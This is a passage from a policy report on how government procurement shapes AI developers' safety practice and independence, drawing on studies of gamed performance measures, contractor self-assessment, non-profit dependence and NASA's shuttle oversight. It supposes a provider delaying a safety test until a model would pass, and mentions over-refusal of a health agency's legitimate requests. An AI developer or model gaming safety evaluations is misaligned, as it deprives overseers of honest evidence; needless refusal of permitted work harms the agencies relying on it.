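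Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that the centres immediately closed the files of trainees who had jobs and kept the others open until the trainee found a job or the 90 days ran out. If the centres had measured employment on the last day of training, the average reported rate would have been 20% lower. Centres that had comfortably beaten their target, or had no hope of reaching it, also tended to close their unsuccessful files before the end of the year, which kept those failures out of the next year's results.

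The centres that most often timed the closing of trainees' files to their advantage had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that this practice harmed the programme's real goal. Staff who watched for the best day to close a file had less time to help people.

In 1990 the Department of Labor began to phase in measures of trainees' employment and earnings in the three months after training. Courty and Marschke later invited 16 centres to take part in a survey, and 13 did. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered questions about the new measures said staff had begun to monitor trainees until the three months ended. Some centres paid for childcare or transport and pressed employers to keep trainees on. All said they stopped contacting trainees after the third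 month. The new measures probably helped some people stay in work, but the centres also focused their efforts on the new measurement date.

The department could have measured the effect of training more directly by comparing trainees with similar people who did not receive it. Such an experiment at only 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million. An agency that buys AI has a similar choice between a quick measure that providers can learn to satisfy and a slow one whose results arrive after the model is out of date. Courty and Marschke advise agencies to expect gaming, watch for it and revise their measures often. Most of the training centres were local public bodies, but a company with more money at stake would have at least as much reason to game a measure. An AI provider might, for example, delay a scheduled safety test until it had a version that was likely to pass.

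### From self-reported to certified cybersecurity

The Pentagon has had similar trouble with contractors that assess themselves. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements. For years, most checked their own compliance. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the required protections. The department later made contractors submit a score from −203 to 110, but they could still calculate it themselves.

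One defence contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the resulting case, according to the US Justice Department. The case shows how wrong a self-assessment could be without the customer noticing, though not how common the problem was.

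The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. It began including the requirement in contracts on November 10, 2025, mostly with self-assessments at first. Under its timetable, many contractors would need a certificate from an approved outside assessor starting November 10, 2026. The certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must confirm every year that the company still complies. It is too early to know whether certified companies suffer fewer successful attacks.

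The programme is probably the closest precedent for a contract term on how an AI developer protects its model weights. It makes outside inspection a condition of winning work and extends that duty to subcontractors that handle the same information. But the first certification terms came about eight years after the security requirements, long enough for AI developers to replace their models many times.

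The certificate covers only the computer systems that handle the Pentagon's information, and contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt. A developer could therefore certify the network it uses for military work and keep the weights of its next commercial model on an uncertified one.

### When contract duties spread

Some government buying rules have affected private customers too. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED. Using data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008, they compared cities that adopted such a rule with similar cities that did not. They excluded cities that also imposed the standard on private builders.

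Private builders registered more projects for LEED certification in cities with a green-building rule for public buildings, and more local architects, engineers and contractors passed the LEED exam. Both increases also appeared in neighbouring cities without such a rule. The effect was no larger in cities whose residents already favoured environmental policies, so the rules probably did not work mainly by raising awareness. Simcoe and Toffel think the rules solved a coordination problem in which builders and suppliers were each waiting for the other to adopt the standard. Public projects gave suppliers enough guaranteed work to begin.

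Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying this result where governments buy little of the product, adopters gain little directly, or the standard is already well established. Governments paid for about 26% of US spending on building maintenance and repair. Private builders had a good reason to copy the public standard, because owners could charge 3% to 5% more rent for certified buildings. The extra design and paperwork cost only about $30,000 for a typical project.

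AI safety lacks some of these advantages. A developer that protects the public from a rare disaster cannot charge the public for it, and no single safety standard is as established as LEED was among builders. But the coordination problem may be similar. Few firms can audit a frontier developer properly, partly because few customers require such audits. If several governments required them, auditors would have a reason to hire and train specialists, and banks and hospitals could use the same auditors. Procurement might therefore affect AI safety more by increasing the supply of competent auditors than through any single contract.

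Hiring rules for federal contractors provide evidence about whether changes made under contract terms last. From 1965, Executive Order 11246 barred contractors from discriminating and required larger ones to plan how to recruit more widely. These duties generally covered a company's whole workforce, including offices that did no government work, so a contract term can in principle apply to much more than the product the government buys.

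Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, compared workplaces where contractors' affirmative action duties began and ended at different times. The study covers firms that were contractors between 1978 and 2004, according to the American Economic Association. In the five years after the duties began, the Black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It continued to grow at a similar rate after the duties ended. Miller argues that this was partly because employers had developed better ways to screen applicants and had no reason to abandon them.

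Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. An earlier study by Fidan Ana Kurtulus compared current contractors with other firms and found an effect of less than 0.1 percentage points that soon disappeared. According to the Richmond Fed, Miller objects to this comparison because the other firms included former contractors that were still changing. But *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, which applied an approach based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014, found no effect on any minority group's employment share or hiring. The same kind of duty can evidently work in one period and fail in another, perhaps because enforcement has weakened or because many firms have already made the easier changes.

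If Miller's explanation is right, a practice required by contract is most likely to outlast the requirement when it makes a company invest in a method that the company then finds useful. An AI developer that built an automated test for leaks of personal data might keep using it for every model, because each further test would be cheap. It would have less reason to keep delaying releases by a month once no customer required it. The government can also end such requirements suddenly, as President Trump did when he revoked the hiring order in January 2025.

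### The case for shaping AI design through procurement

Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that governments should use military contracts to influence how AI systems are designed. Engineers choose a system's training data, structure and methods of human control early, and changing these later is difficult and expensive. A government can influence those choices by stating its requirements before it chooses a supplier, while a legal review of the finished weapon often comes too late to do so.

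She proposes two kinds of requirement. The first would turn the laws of war into criteria that officials can check, and exclude any supplier that could not show it met them. The second would award points to bids for other qualities, such as how well people can trace a system's decisions. The contract would also require the supplier to accept new legal reviews after major updates and make any changes those reviews called for. If several large buyers used similar criteria, she expects companies to apply them to all their products. She compares this with the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than several.

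Requirements like these could give a careful company an advantage over a cheaper, careless one, and governments can introduce them without waiting for a treaty. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues more broadly for using procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' checks alongside regulation. It argues that standard disclosures about AI systems would make all of these work better, because buyers need to be able to compare systems' safety before they can reward it. None of this shows that a government has yet changed an AI developer's practice through such requirements.

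For *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) used public documents, interviews and a workshop to study how states are adapting their buying processes. They conclude that procurement can put promises of responsible military AI into practice, "but only if deliberately structured to do so". They had difficulty establishing how states were applying such promises in their new, faster processes. They recommend that governments tell suppliers in advance what error rates, documents and tests they will accept, and keep their own ability to test suppliers' claims.

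The Brussels Effect depends on how expensive it is to make separate versions. Training a new frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to do it for one agency. A government that required safer training data would therefore probably improve the model for everyone. Adjusting refusals or filters is much cheaper, so a developer can give the government one version and the public another. Refusals and filters are also the parts of a model that governments can most easily influence.

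### Have contracts changed any developer's safety practice?

There appears to be no public record of a developer changing how it trains, secures or releases models for all its customers because a government contract required it. The best-documented changes concern particular government systems.

OpenAI promised classifiers and security-cleared staff for its Pentagon work. These are real safety measures, and the company may learn things from them that help elsewhere. But OpenAI wanted them so it could enforce its own limits, so they are poor evidence that the government made a developer more careful.

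Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions for the Pentagon and helped to fix unwanted refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In both cases, a government customer changed what the developer supplied, mainly by getting it to make the model available for more tasks. This does not necessarily make the model less safe, since refusing a health agency's legitimate request protects nobody. The Pentagon also proposed "minimal refusal rates" for OpenAI, and Google is reportedly obliged to adjust its filters, which suggests that customers are pressing developers to loosen safeguards. Both theories would predict this pressure, because refusals are easy to count and annoy the customer.

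Security is the part of a developer's safety practice that contract terms are most likely to change. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which requires a company to have its senior managers vetted and to protect classified material. A developer that learned to guard classified work might use the same methods to protect its model weights, but nobody has shown publicly that this has happened. The Pentagon's risk-forecasting exercises could also have a wider effect, because a developer that had to explain how its next model might go wrong might discover a danger it had missed and fix it for all its users.

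This lack of evidence only weakly suggests that contracts have no effect. The government redacted many of the Pentagon deliverables, and a developer might change its practices without saying why. GSA's clause took effect only in October 2026. Researchers could learn more by following developers before and after they accept such a clause, as Miller did with workplaces. They would need a consistent record of how each developer tests and protects its models.

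### What state safety laws cover

Three US states have passed laws that directly regulate the safety practices of frontier developers, whether or not those developers sell to the government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

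| Area of safety practice | GSA's final clause | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, and a government right to test it | A published framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk |
| Security | Reports of incidents that affect government data | The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights |
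| Release | 30 days' notice before the agency's model changes | A public report, with a summary of risk assessments, by the time a new frontier model is released |
| Internal use | No duty | The framework must cover risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state regular summaries |
| Employees' warnings | No duty | Protection for certain employees who report serious dangers |

SB 53 covers all four areas in which contract terms are rare. It also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. These incidents include some cases in which a developer loses control of a model, even if no government data is involved.

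New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds a stronger check, annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which will begin in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The Illinois law could help create demand for auditors, as public building rules did for LEED specialists.

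These laws also have weaknesses. California lets each developer write its own framework, much as the prison standards let each prison write its own policies. Several leading developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so in part the law makes existing promises enforceable. Fines under the California law, and for a first violation in New York, are capped at $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Because the laws focus on catastrophic risk, they also leave out most of what would worry the benefits agency. For example, SB 53 probably wouldn't cover an assistant that revealed one claimant's medical records, which would be a serious matter under GSA's clause.

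California also allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A contract could prevent this while it lasted by requiring the developer to keep following the version in force when it was signed.

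## Does government money make a provider less independent?

A provider can lose independence even if its contract terms apply only to the contracted work. It may hire the people its customer prefers, drop projects the customer dislikes or keep quiet about the customer's mistakes. Researchers have studied this longest in non-profit social services, where many American agencies once funded mainly by fees and donations came to depend on government contracts.

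### How contracts changed non-profit agencies

*Nonprofit Organizations, Government and the Welfare State* (Smith and Lipsky, 1989) draws on research in New England and thirty case studies of service agencies. By 1988 Massachusetts had budgeted over $750 million, about 7% of its state budget, to buy social services from more than 1,200 contractors. In 1986, government supplied an average of 59% of the income of Child Welfare League of America members.

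Smith and Lipsky argue that officials and agencies start with different priorities. Officials have to show that they treat citizens alike, while agencies tend to focus on the individual client. When contracts were small, officials mostly deferred to the agencies' judgement. As spending grew, officials had to account for more money, so they added rules, and the agencies gradually came to work more like government offices.

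The change affected whom the agencies employed and whom they helped. Feminist volunteers had founded many of the shelters for battered women, but officials pressed the shelters to hire professional staff. Officials also limited how long women could stay, although the shelters preferred to let each woman stay until she could manage alone. Many Massachusetts contracts had let agencies accept anyone, until the state replaced them with contracts that limited agencies to clients it referred. Emergency shelters for teenagers were founded to help before problems got worse, but they took in increasingly disturbed teenagers because officials wanted the neediest served first.

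Many of these demands were reasonable on their own, such as requiring a shelter to have a safe kitchen. But a shelter that must remodel its kitchen may be unable to afford the used car it needs to help residents look for housing. The contract therefore also affects how an agency spends its private donations.

Agencies that had been least like government changed the most. Those founded to win government contracts had less to change, because they had followed official expectations from the start. Some agencies resisted. One child welfare agency gave up a contract when the state told it to reduce its staff's involvement with clients, and then struggled financially. Some food banks accepted new eligibility rules and asked the required questions, but still fed everyone.

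Officials rarely cancelled a contract because an agency had criticised them, but they could punish the agency by delaying a request for more money, ordering another audit or steering the next contract elsewhere. Many agency directors therefore tried to be "model citizens", defending officials at legislative hearings and accepting troublesome clients whom officials needed to place. Smith and Lipsky admit that it is often hard to tell whether an agency supported officials because it agreed with them or because it wanted a favour.

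*Government Provision of Social Services Through Nonprofit Organisations* (Lipsky and Smith, 1990) calls such an arrangement a "contracting regime". Each side learns what the other expects and acts on it without waiting for an order. The two sides depend on each other, but government is the stronger partner and gradually gets contractors to accept its practices. Governments could never inspect every contractor closely, so the regime relies on contractors sharing the government's standards.

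These case studies explain well how contracts change an agency, but they cannot show how much of the change the contracts caused. Some agencies would probably have hired more professionals as they grew, regardless of where their funding came from.

### The theory of resource dependence

The best-known general explanation is in *The External Control of Organizations*, where Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argue that an organisation has to respond to whoever controls the resources it needs. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) summarises the underlying theory of power, in which one organisation has power over another to the extent that it controls something the other values and cannot get elsewhere. The resource may be money, equipment, information or public legitimacy. Two organisations can have power over each other at the same time.

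A customer's share of revenue is therefore only a rough measure of its power. Suppose one customer supplies 30% of a company's income, but others are waiting to buy the same product. Another supplies 1% but also issues a licence that the company needs for half its sales. The company would risk much less by offending the first customer than the second.

Pfeffer and Salancik include two studies of governments' influence on businesses, which are more like AI developers than charities are. In one, Israeli managers were asked how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. Those whose firms sold a larger share of their output to the government said they would give up more. In the other, US defence contractors that depended more on government replied more positively to women seeking jobs, at a time when the law required contractors to recruit women. Both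 results are correlations, and the managers only said what they would do. The second result also suggests that dependence can make a company behave better, if the government wants something good and pays attention to it.

Wry and colleagues examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority mentioned it only in passing. Researchers have tested some of the theory's more specific predictions, mostly about mergers, alliances and company boards, and these have largely held up. Wry and colleagues think researchers have neglected the book's most distinctive point, that an organisation depends on many others whose demands conflict. An AI developer also needs investors, engineers, cloud companies and private customers, and any of them may want the opposite of what the Pentagon wants.

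### Do funded organisations stop speaking out?

If depending on government money silences organisations, those that receive it should be less active in politics. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) tested this on two very different groups in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*.

The first was a national sample of 1,236 religious congregations. About 3% of American congregations received government money for social services. Of those, 59% had taken part in at least one of eight political activities, such as lobbying or registering voters, compared with 41% of the rest. Congregations that are active in their communities might be more likely both to seek grants and to enter politics, so Chaves and colleagues adjusted for community involvement, size, religious tradition and other differences. Funded congregations were still at least as likely to take part in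 each activity, and their odds of organising a demonstration or march were more than three times those of other congregations.

The second group was other non-profits in Minneapolis and St. Paul. The researchers interviewed 229 of them in 1980 and followed the survivors until 1994, when 156 remained, so the researchers could check whether an organisation that had government money at the start of a period lobbied in the following years.

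| Period | Lobbied, without government money at the start | Lobbied, with government money at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | 13% | 35% |
| 1984–1988 | 16% | 33% |
| 1988–1992 | 20% | 25% |
| 1992–1994 | 17% | 40% |

After similar adjustments, three of the twelve estimates of the effect on lobbying were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. Chaves and colleagues conclude that government funding either increases political activity or leaves it unchanged.

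They think the pressure to keep quiet is real. They cite a survey in which 68% of non-profit executives wrongly believed that a group with government funding could not lobby at all. One organisation for children with intellectual disabilities split in two so that one part could campaign while the other held the state contracts. But funding also gives an organisation something to lobby for, and officials who need its services may hesitate to punish it. These effects seem at least to offset the pressure to keep quiet.

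Later research mostly agrees. Jiahuan Lu's *Fear the Government?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 218 estimates from 38 studies, found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy. Kim, Macindoe and Faulk's *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy* (2025) sorted 19 kinds of political engagement into three groups and found that organisations with a larger share of government funding did more of all three, including adversarial engagement. Access to government money mattered more than how heavily an organisation relied on it.

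In the European Union's lobbying register, by contrast, organisations that get a larger share of their budget from governments spend less on lobbying. *Advocacy on a Tightrope*, by Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues, cites earlier studies suggesting that organisations relying more on public money also tend to work with officials from the inside and confront them less.

### Why an organisation can stay vocal and lose control

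De Corte and Verschuere, in *Strategic management in the welfare state*, report on a survey of managers at 255 non-profits in Flanders, Belgium, about both the organisations' advocacy and the organisations' freedom to run their own work. The non-profits worked on poverty, elderly care, youth care or the integration of ethnic minorities, and many got more than half their budget from the Flemish government.

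Public money made no measurable difference to the share of effort these organisations put into advocacy. But the more an organisation relied on it, the less freedom its managers reported in choosing its mission, clients, working procedures and intended results. *The Impact of Public Resource Dependence on the Autonomy of NPOs*, which reports the second finding, adds that the picture is "less black and white than presumed" once one considers how government consults an organisation and how capable the organisation is. The managers were describing their own impressions, and constant government paperwork may make them feel less free than they are.

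Still, the two findings are consistent, because contracts regulate services directly but usually don't restrict speech. About 73% of the Flemish organisations had to answer to the government on at least five of six subjects, which included the quality and quantity of their services and the people they served. An official who wants a shelter to accept different clients can write that into the contract. A term against criticism would be much harder to write, and the official would have less reason to want one if the shelter mainly campaigns for a bigger shelter budget.

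Some of the campaigning that researchers count may come from dependence on government money. A shelter with a state contract has a reason to lobby for higher payments, unlike a shelter that lives on donations. Chaves and colleagues could see whether an organisation lobbied but not what it asked for, and they point out that a larger budget may also mean more beds for clients. Smith and Lipsky found that only a few of the agencies they surveyed worked on issues that did not directly concern the agency, even where better jobs or benefits might have helped its clients more.

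An AI developer's public statements are therefore weak evidence for or against its independence. A company could regularly publish essays about AI risk while its customer decided which safeguards it built. To judge its independence, an observer would need to know who chooses its research projects, who decides when a model is ready and who can say no to a customer.

### How much AI developers earn from government

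The largest AI companies get a far smaller share of their income from government than the non-profits did. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, which is at most $100 million a year when spread over two years. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, so the agreement could supply about 0.2% of its revenue. The Child Welfare League's members got a share roughly 300 times as large from government.

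The comparison is incomplete. OpenAI's revenue was only about $10 billion a year when it signed, so the ceiling equalled about 1% of revenue. The company also sells to other agencies and has a newer classified agreement. But the Pentagon had committed only a small part of the ceiling by March 2026. Even if OpenAI's total government sales were ten times the ceiling, 98% of its revenue would come from elsewhere.

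Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so the same $100 million a year would be less than 0.03% of its revenue. Integrators can depend much more on government money. Palantir, which put Claude into its military software, got about 55% of its revenue from government customers in 2024. Officials who want to influence how a model works in the field may find it easier to pressure a company like Palantir than the developer.

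xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars a year from NASA and the Pentagon, mainly for launches and satellites. SpaceX could therefore lose a great deal by angering the government over an AI contract, even if that contract were tiny.

Most congregations in the study by Chaves and colleagues also depended little on government money, and only seven received more than 10% of their income from it. Their experience is mildly reassuring about developers, but the comparison is limited because a congregation that loses a small grant does not usually risk losing its other donors as well.

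### Dependence that revenue does not measure

AI companies want more from government than payment. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access for $1. Such an offer can win goodwill as well as future customers.

Resource dependence theory suggests looking for things that only the government can supply:

- **Security clearances.** A developer needs cleared staff and approved facilities for classified work, and no private customer can grant either. Once it has paid for them, it has a reason to keep the work that justifies them. Smith and Lipsky describe food banks that bought trucks and freezers for government programmes, and treatment centres left with costly buildings when a contract ended.
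- **Permits, land and power.** Developers need data centres, and these need electricity. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. States, local governments and utilities also control much of what a data centre needs, so Washington's power here is real but shared.
- **Regulators' goodwill.** The federal government brings antitrust cases, sets export rules and can try to override state AI laws. A company may want to avoid a quarrel with the Pentagon if it is asking another part of the same administration for help.
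- **Sales to other contractors.** If the government's measures had cost Anthropic $2 billion in 2026, at the low end of its own estimate, the loss would have been 20 times the most it could have earned in a year from its Pentagon agreement.

That last comparison shows how misleading the usual measure can be. The Pentagon was a minor customer of Anthropic, but it could influence many larger ones. The courts allowed the government less of this power than it had tried to use, but companies negotiating in private must still consider what officials might do before a judge stops them.

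Developers also have sources of independence that few charities had. They sell to millions of private customers in many countries, and some of those customers would object if a company seemed too close to the US military. Their investors can cover years of losses. Their engineers are hard to replace and can find work elsewhere.

The staffing changes that Smith and Lipsky observed have faint parallels at OpenAI. The company appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024. A year later the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve. OpenAI had its own reasons to appoint Nakasone, who knows a great deal about protecting secrets from foreign hackers. But people with military ties may also be more sympathetic to military requests, whether or not anybody intended that.

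### Why OpenAI and Google changed their military policies

A company may relax a policy because officials press it to, because it wants more sales, or because its leaders have changed their minds. All three reasons can apply at once. The timing of the change and what the company is willing to give up can help distinguish between them.

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its service to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, and gave the example of cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI signed its large Pentagon agreement in June 2025, about 17 months after the policy change.

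OpenAI had little military income to protect, so existing dependence is a poor explanation for why it relaxed its ban on military use. The prospect of earning such income is a better explanation, since a company that bans military use cannot sell to the military. OpenAI may also have sincerely thought the ban was too broad. A blanket ban would have covered harmless work such as finding flaws in military software, which people who worry about autonomous weapons can still support. There appears to be no public evidence that officials demanded the change.

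Google has changed its position on military AI twice. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its Maven contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon five months later.

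Google had more reason than OpenAI to want official goodwill, because it was defending two federal antitrust cases at the time. Nobody has shown publicly that this affected the decision, and competition is at least as likely a cause. In late 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies, Anthropic began supplying its own models to them through Palantir, and OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Google's leaders could see rivals entering a market that Google had chosen to stay out of. They may also have come to believe, as they wrote, that helping democratic governments was right.

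When several companies make similar changes within about a year, a shared cause is more likely than a separate threat to each one. That cause might be the new market, fear of Chinese progress or a change in political mood. Any of these could have led to the changes without the government using its power as a customer, although its spending created the market.

### Altman's remarks and the employees' letters

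The government had begun to punish Anthropic days before Altman said that OpenAI's employees do not make operational decisions, so he had good reason to reassure officials. The remark also protected a valuable deal. But many people with nothing to gain believe that elected governments should run military operations, and Altman may believe it too. We can't tell from the remark alone which motive mattered most.

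OpenAI has also disagreed with its customer publicly, saying that the government should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Its amended surveillance terms suggest that public criticism could influence its decisions too. But it left most decisions about use to the government. Like the Flemish non-profits, OpenAI still speaks up but has less say over how its service is used, although it may never have wanted that say, unlike them.

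People inside the companies disagreed about military work. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but Google went ahead with its agreement.

In 2018 a similar protest had ended a contract. The different outcome this time probably had more to do with employees' weaker position than with pressure from officials. According to resource dependence theory, employees have power if the company needs them and they might leave, and a few hundred signatures at a company with more than 180,000 employees may not have seemed like much of a threat. Military AI had also become a larger market, and Google could no longer assume that its rivals would stay out of it.

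### Anthropic as a counterexample

Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can take government money and still refuse something the government badly wants. Anthropic kept its two exceptions after an explicit threat and lost business as a result. Commercial motives explain this decision less well than they explain the other companies' decisions, though the refusal brought some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days, and some engineers may prefer to work for a company that has defended its principles even when it lost business.

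But the case is consistent with resource dependence theory, which predicts that an organisation with other sources of income can refuse more easily. Anthropic had plenty of private customers. The child welfare agency that Smith and Lipsky describe also refused its government's terms, though it had far fewer other resources. They also found that agencies committed to a specific mission were more likely to resist, which fits Anthropic, whose founders say they started it to make AI safer.

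The final dispute also doesn't show which restrictions Anthropic had already dropped. Anthropic may have dropped some out of conviction, since Amodei supports many military uses, and others to please an important customer. The two exceptions show where Anthropic would stop making concessions, but not what its policy would have been without the Pentagon as a customer.

### The "soft nationalization" argument

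Some AI governance researchers expect government influence to grow into what they call "soft nationalization". They think the US government will leave AI developers in private hands but increasingly control what they do as it comes to see AI as vital to national security. Besides using procurement, it could place overseers inside companies, direct research projects, restrict customers, vet staff, classify research or buy shares.

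They think full public ownership is less likely. The government would have to buy companies worth trillions of dollars or separate their AI laboratories from the businesses built around them. It may also not want most of what it would acquire, because officials care much more about cyber operations and weapons than about a chatbot that plans holidays. A common objection is that these obstacles would look small to a government that believed superintelligence was about to arrive. On that view, soft nationalization may only be a stage on the way to full public ownership.

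Several events fit the prediction, including NSPM-11's rules against companies disabling AI systems and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which shows it is willing to own part of a technology company.

The argument has weaknesses, however. If every regulation, contract and subsidy counts as a step towards nationalization, almost any event will seem to confirm the argument. The government has also not acted as a single body with a plan. GSA and the Pentagon ended up on opposite sides over "any lawful use" terms, and courts have limited some of what officials tried to do. Companies also influence policy, as they did with GSA's clause, and lobby Congress over the rules.

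A provider's independence also depends on what the government controls. The Pentagon has mostly tried to decide how officials may use a model and to make sure that nobody can cut off their access to it. A government that had softly nationalized a developer would also decide what it trained, whom it hired and when it released a model to the public. One sign of a move in that direction would be officials beginning to apply NSPM-11's approval rule to the commercial versions of a model. A developer that needed the Pentagon's permission to update the product it sells to everyone would have lost much of its independence, even if the Pentagon still supplied only 0.2% of its revenue.

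## Does being a customer weaken the government's oversight?

A government that buys AI from a developer may also have to regulate, investigate or sue that developer. Officials who rely on the product may do those jobs less well, and they may be reluctant to look closely at how their own agency uses it. A government could scrutinize the developer well but neglect to scrutinize the agency, or the reverse.

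### How buying can hurt or help

Suppose our benefits agency has used its AI assistant for two years. The agency's head has praised it in public, so evidence of bad advice would be embarrassing. The agency has closed half its telephone lines, so many claimants would have nobody to ask if the assistant were switched off. The two specialists who wrote the acceptance test have left, and none of the remaining staff can tell whether the provider's explanation of a fault makes sense. If a journalist asks for the test results, the provider can call them a trade secret, and if the agency were a military one, it could classify them.

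In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever checks an AI organisation should not be paid by it or answerable to it. The developer doesn't pay the benefits agency, but the agency would still lose a lot if it found a serious fault.

Being a customer can also improve a government's oversight. The agency sees how the assistant behaves with real claimants, can question the provider's engineers and can withhold payment without first winning a court case. A regulator with no contract might have none of these advantages.

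The US Air Force's rocket launches suggest how much a well-advised buyer can achieve. The Aerospace Corporation, a separate organisation with about 2,200 technical staff, checks each launch vehicle from its design requirements through to flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), these launches had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks may not explain the whole difference, because the Air Force may also have chosen more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch.

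### Thin management in New York's social services

Many public buyers have no equivalent of the Aerospace Corporation. For *The Mythology of Privatization in Contracting for Social Services*, Van Slyke (2003) interviewed 35 public and non-profit managers who worked on contracts in five New York counties. Only one county chose its providers by competitive bidding. The others usually had at most two providers for a service, and those two often did different work. One county, for example, had a residential shelter for domestic violence victims and a separate non-residential service.

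One public manager had 12 staff to manage more than 500 providers, or about 42 each. She said monitoring got the least attention because policymakers did not ask about it every day. Managers also said legislators would more readily approve $90,000 for a contract than the same amount for two new employees. Spending on contracts could therefore grow while the number of staff checking them fell. As agencies lost expertise, they asked providers to help write the measures officials would use to judge those same providers.

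Gratitude could weaken monitoring too. During a delay in the state budget, one non-profit director used her political contacts to get all the contractors in a programme paid. The programme's public manager kept renewing the director's contract and rarely monitored her organisation. Most public managers said they favoured certain providers partly because they trusted those providers to keep the agency out of a scandal.

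Van Slyke studied only five counties in one state and did not measure whether clients received worse services. Competition is stronger in AI, where several companies sell models of similar quality, although an agency that adds AI to its existing office software may have little choice of supplier. AI contracting resembles Van Slyke's counties much more closely in its shortage of qualified staff. Tillipman and Schooner (2025), in *Institutional Amnesia And The Neglect Of The Federal Acquisition Workforce*, report that Congress cut the defence buying workforce by about half after 1989. They also cite findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that contractors lead most of the Pentagon's software programmes and that the government has a "severe shortage" of staff with AI expertise.

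Tillipman and Schooner blame understaffing for a series of procurement failures, including badly designed Coast Guard ships. They chose cases that went wrong and did not compare them with well-staffed projects, so their examples do not show how often understaffing leads to failure.

### NASA's move from oversight to "insight"

In 1996 NASA handed much of the space shuttle's operation to United Space Alliance, a company jointly owned by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. The company would provide "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept "insight" through reviews and performance data. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Its own shuttle workforce, which was already shrinking before the contract, fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA came to rely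 on the contractor to identify and solve problems.

Under the contract, United Space Alliance had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee, but it also kept 35% of whatever it saved. An advisory panel reviewed the arrangement in 1996 and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team urged NASA to make its safety staff independent overseers again instead of mere "safety auditors".

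In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from its external fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The accident investigation board concluded that NASA's culture and organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It criticised budget cuts, pressure to keep to the launch schedule and the loss of in-house expertise. It also criticised NASA for letting programmes "buy" their safety services, because the safety experts then depended for their jobs on the programmes they were supposed to check.

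The 1996 contract was only one of several influences. It did not cover the external tank, because the NASA centre responsible for it had resisted the transfer. NASA's own managers decided during the flight that the foam strike was not a safety issue. NASA's safety staff had also been too weak before the *Challenger* accident in 1986, ten years before the contract.

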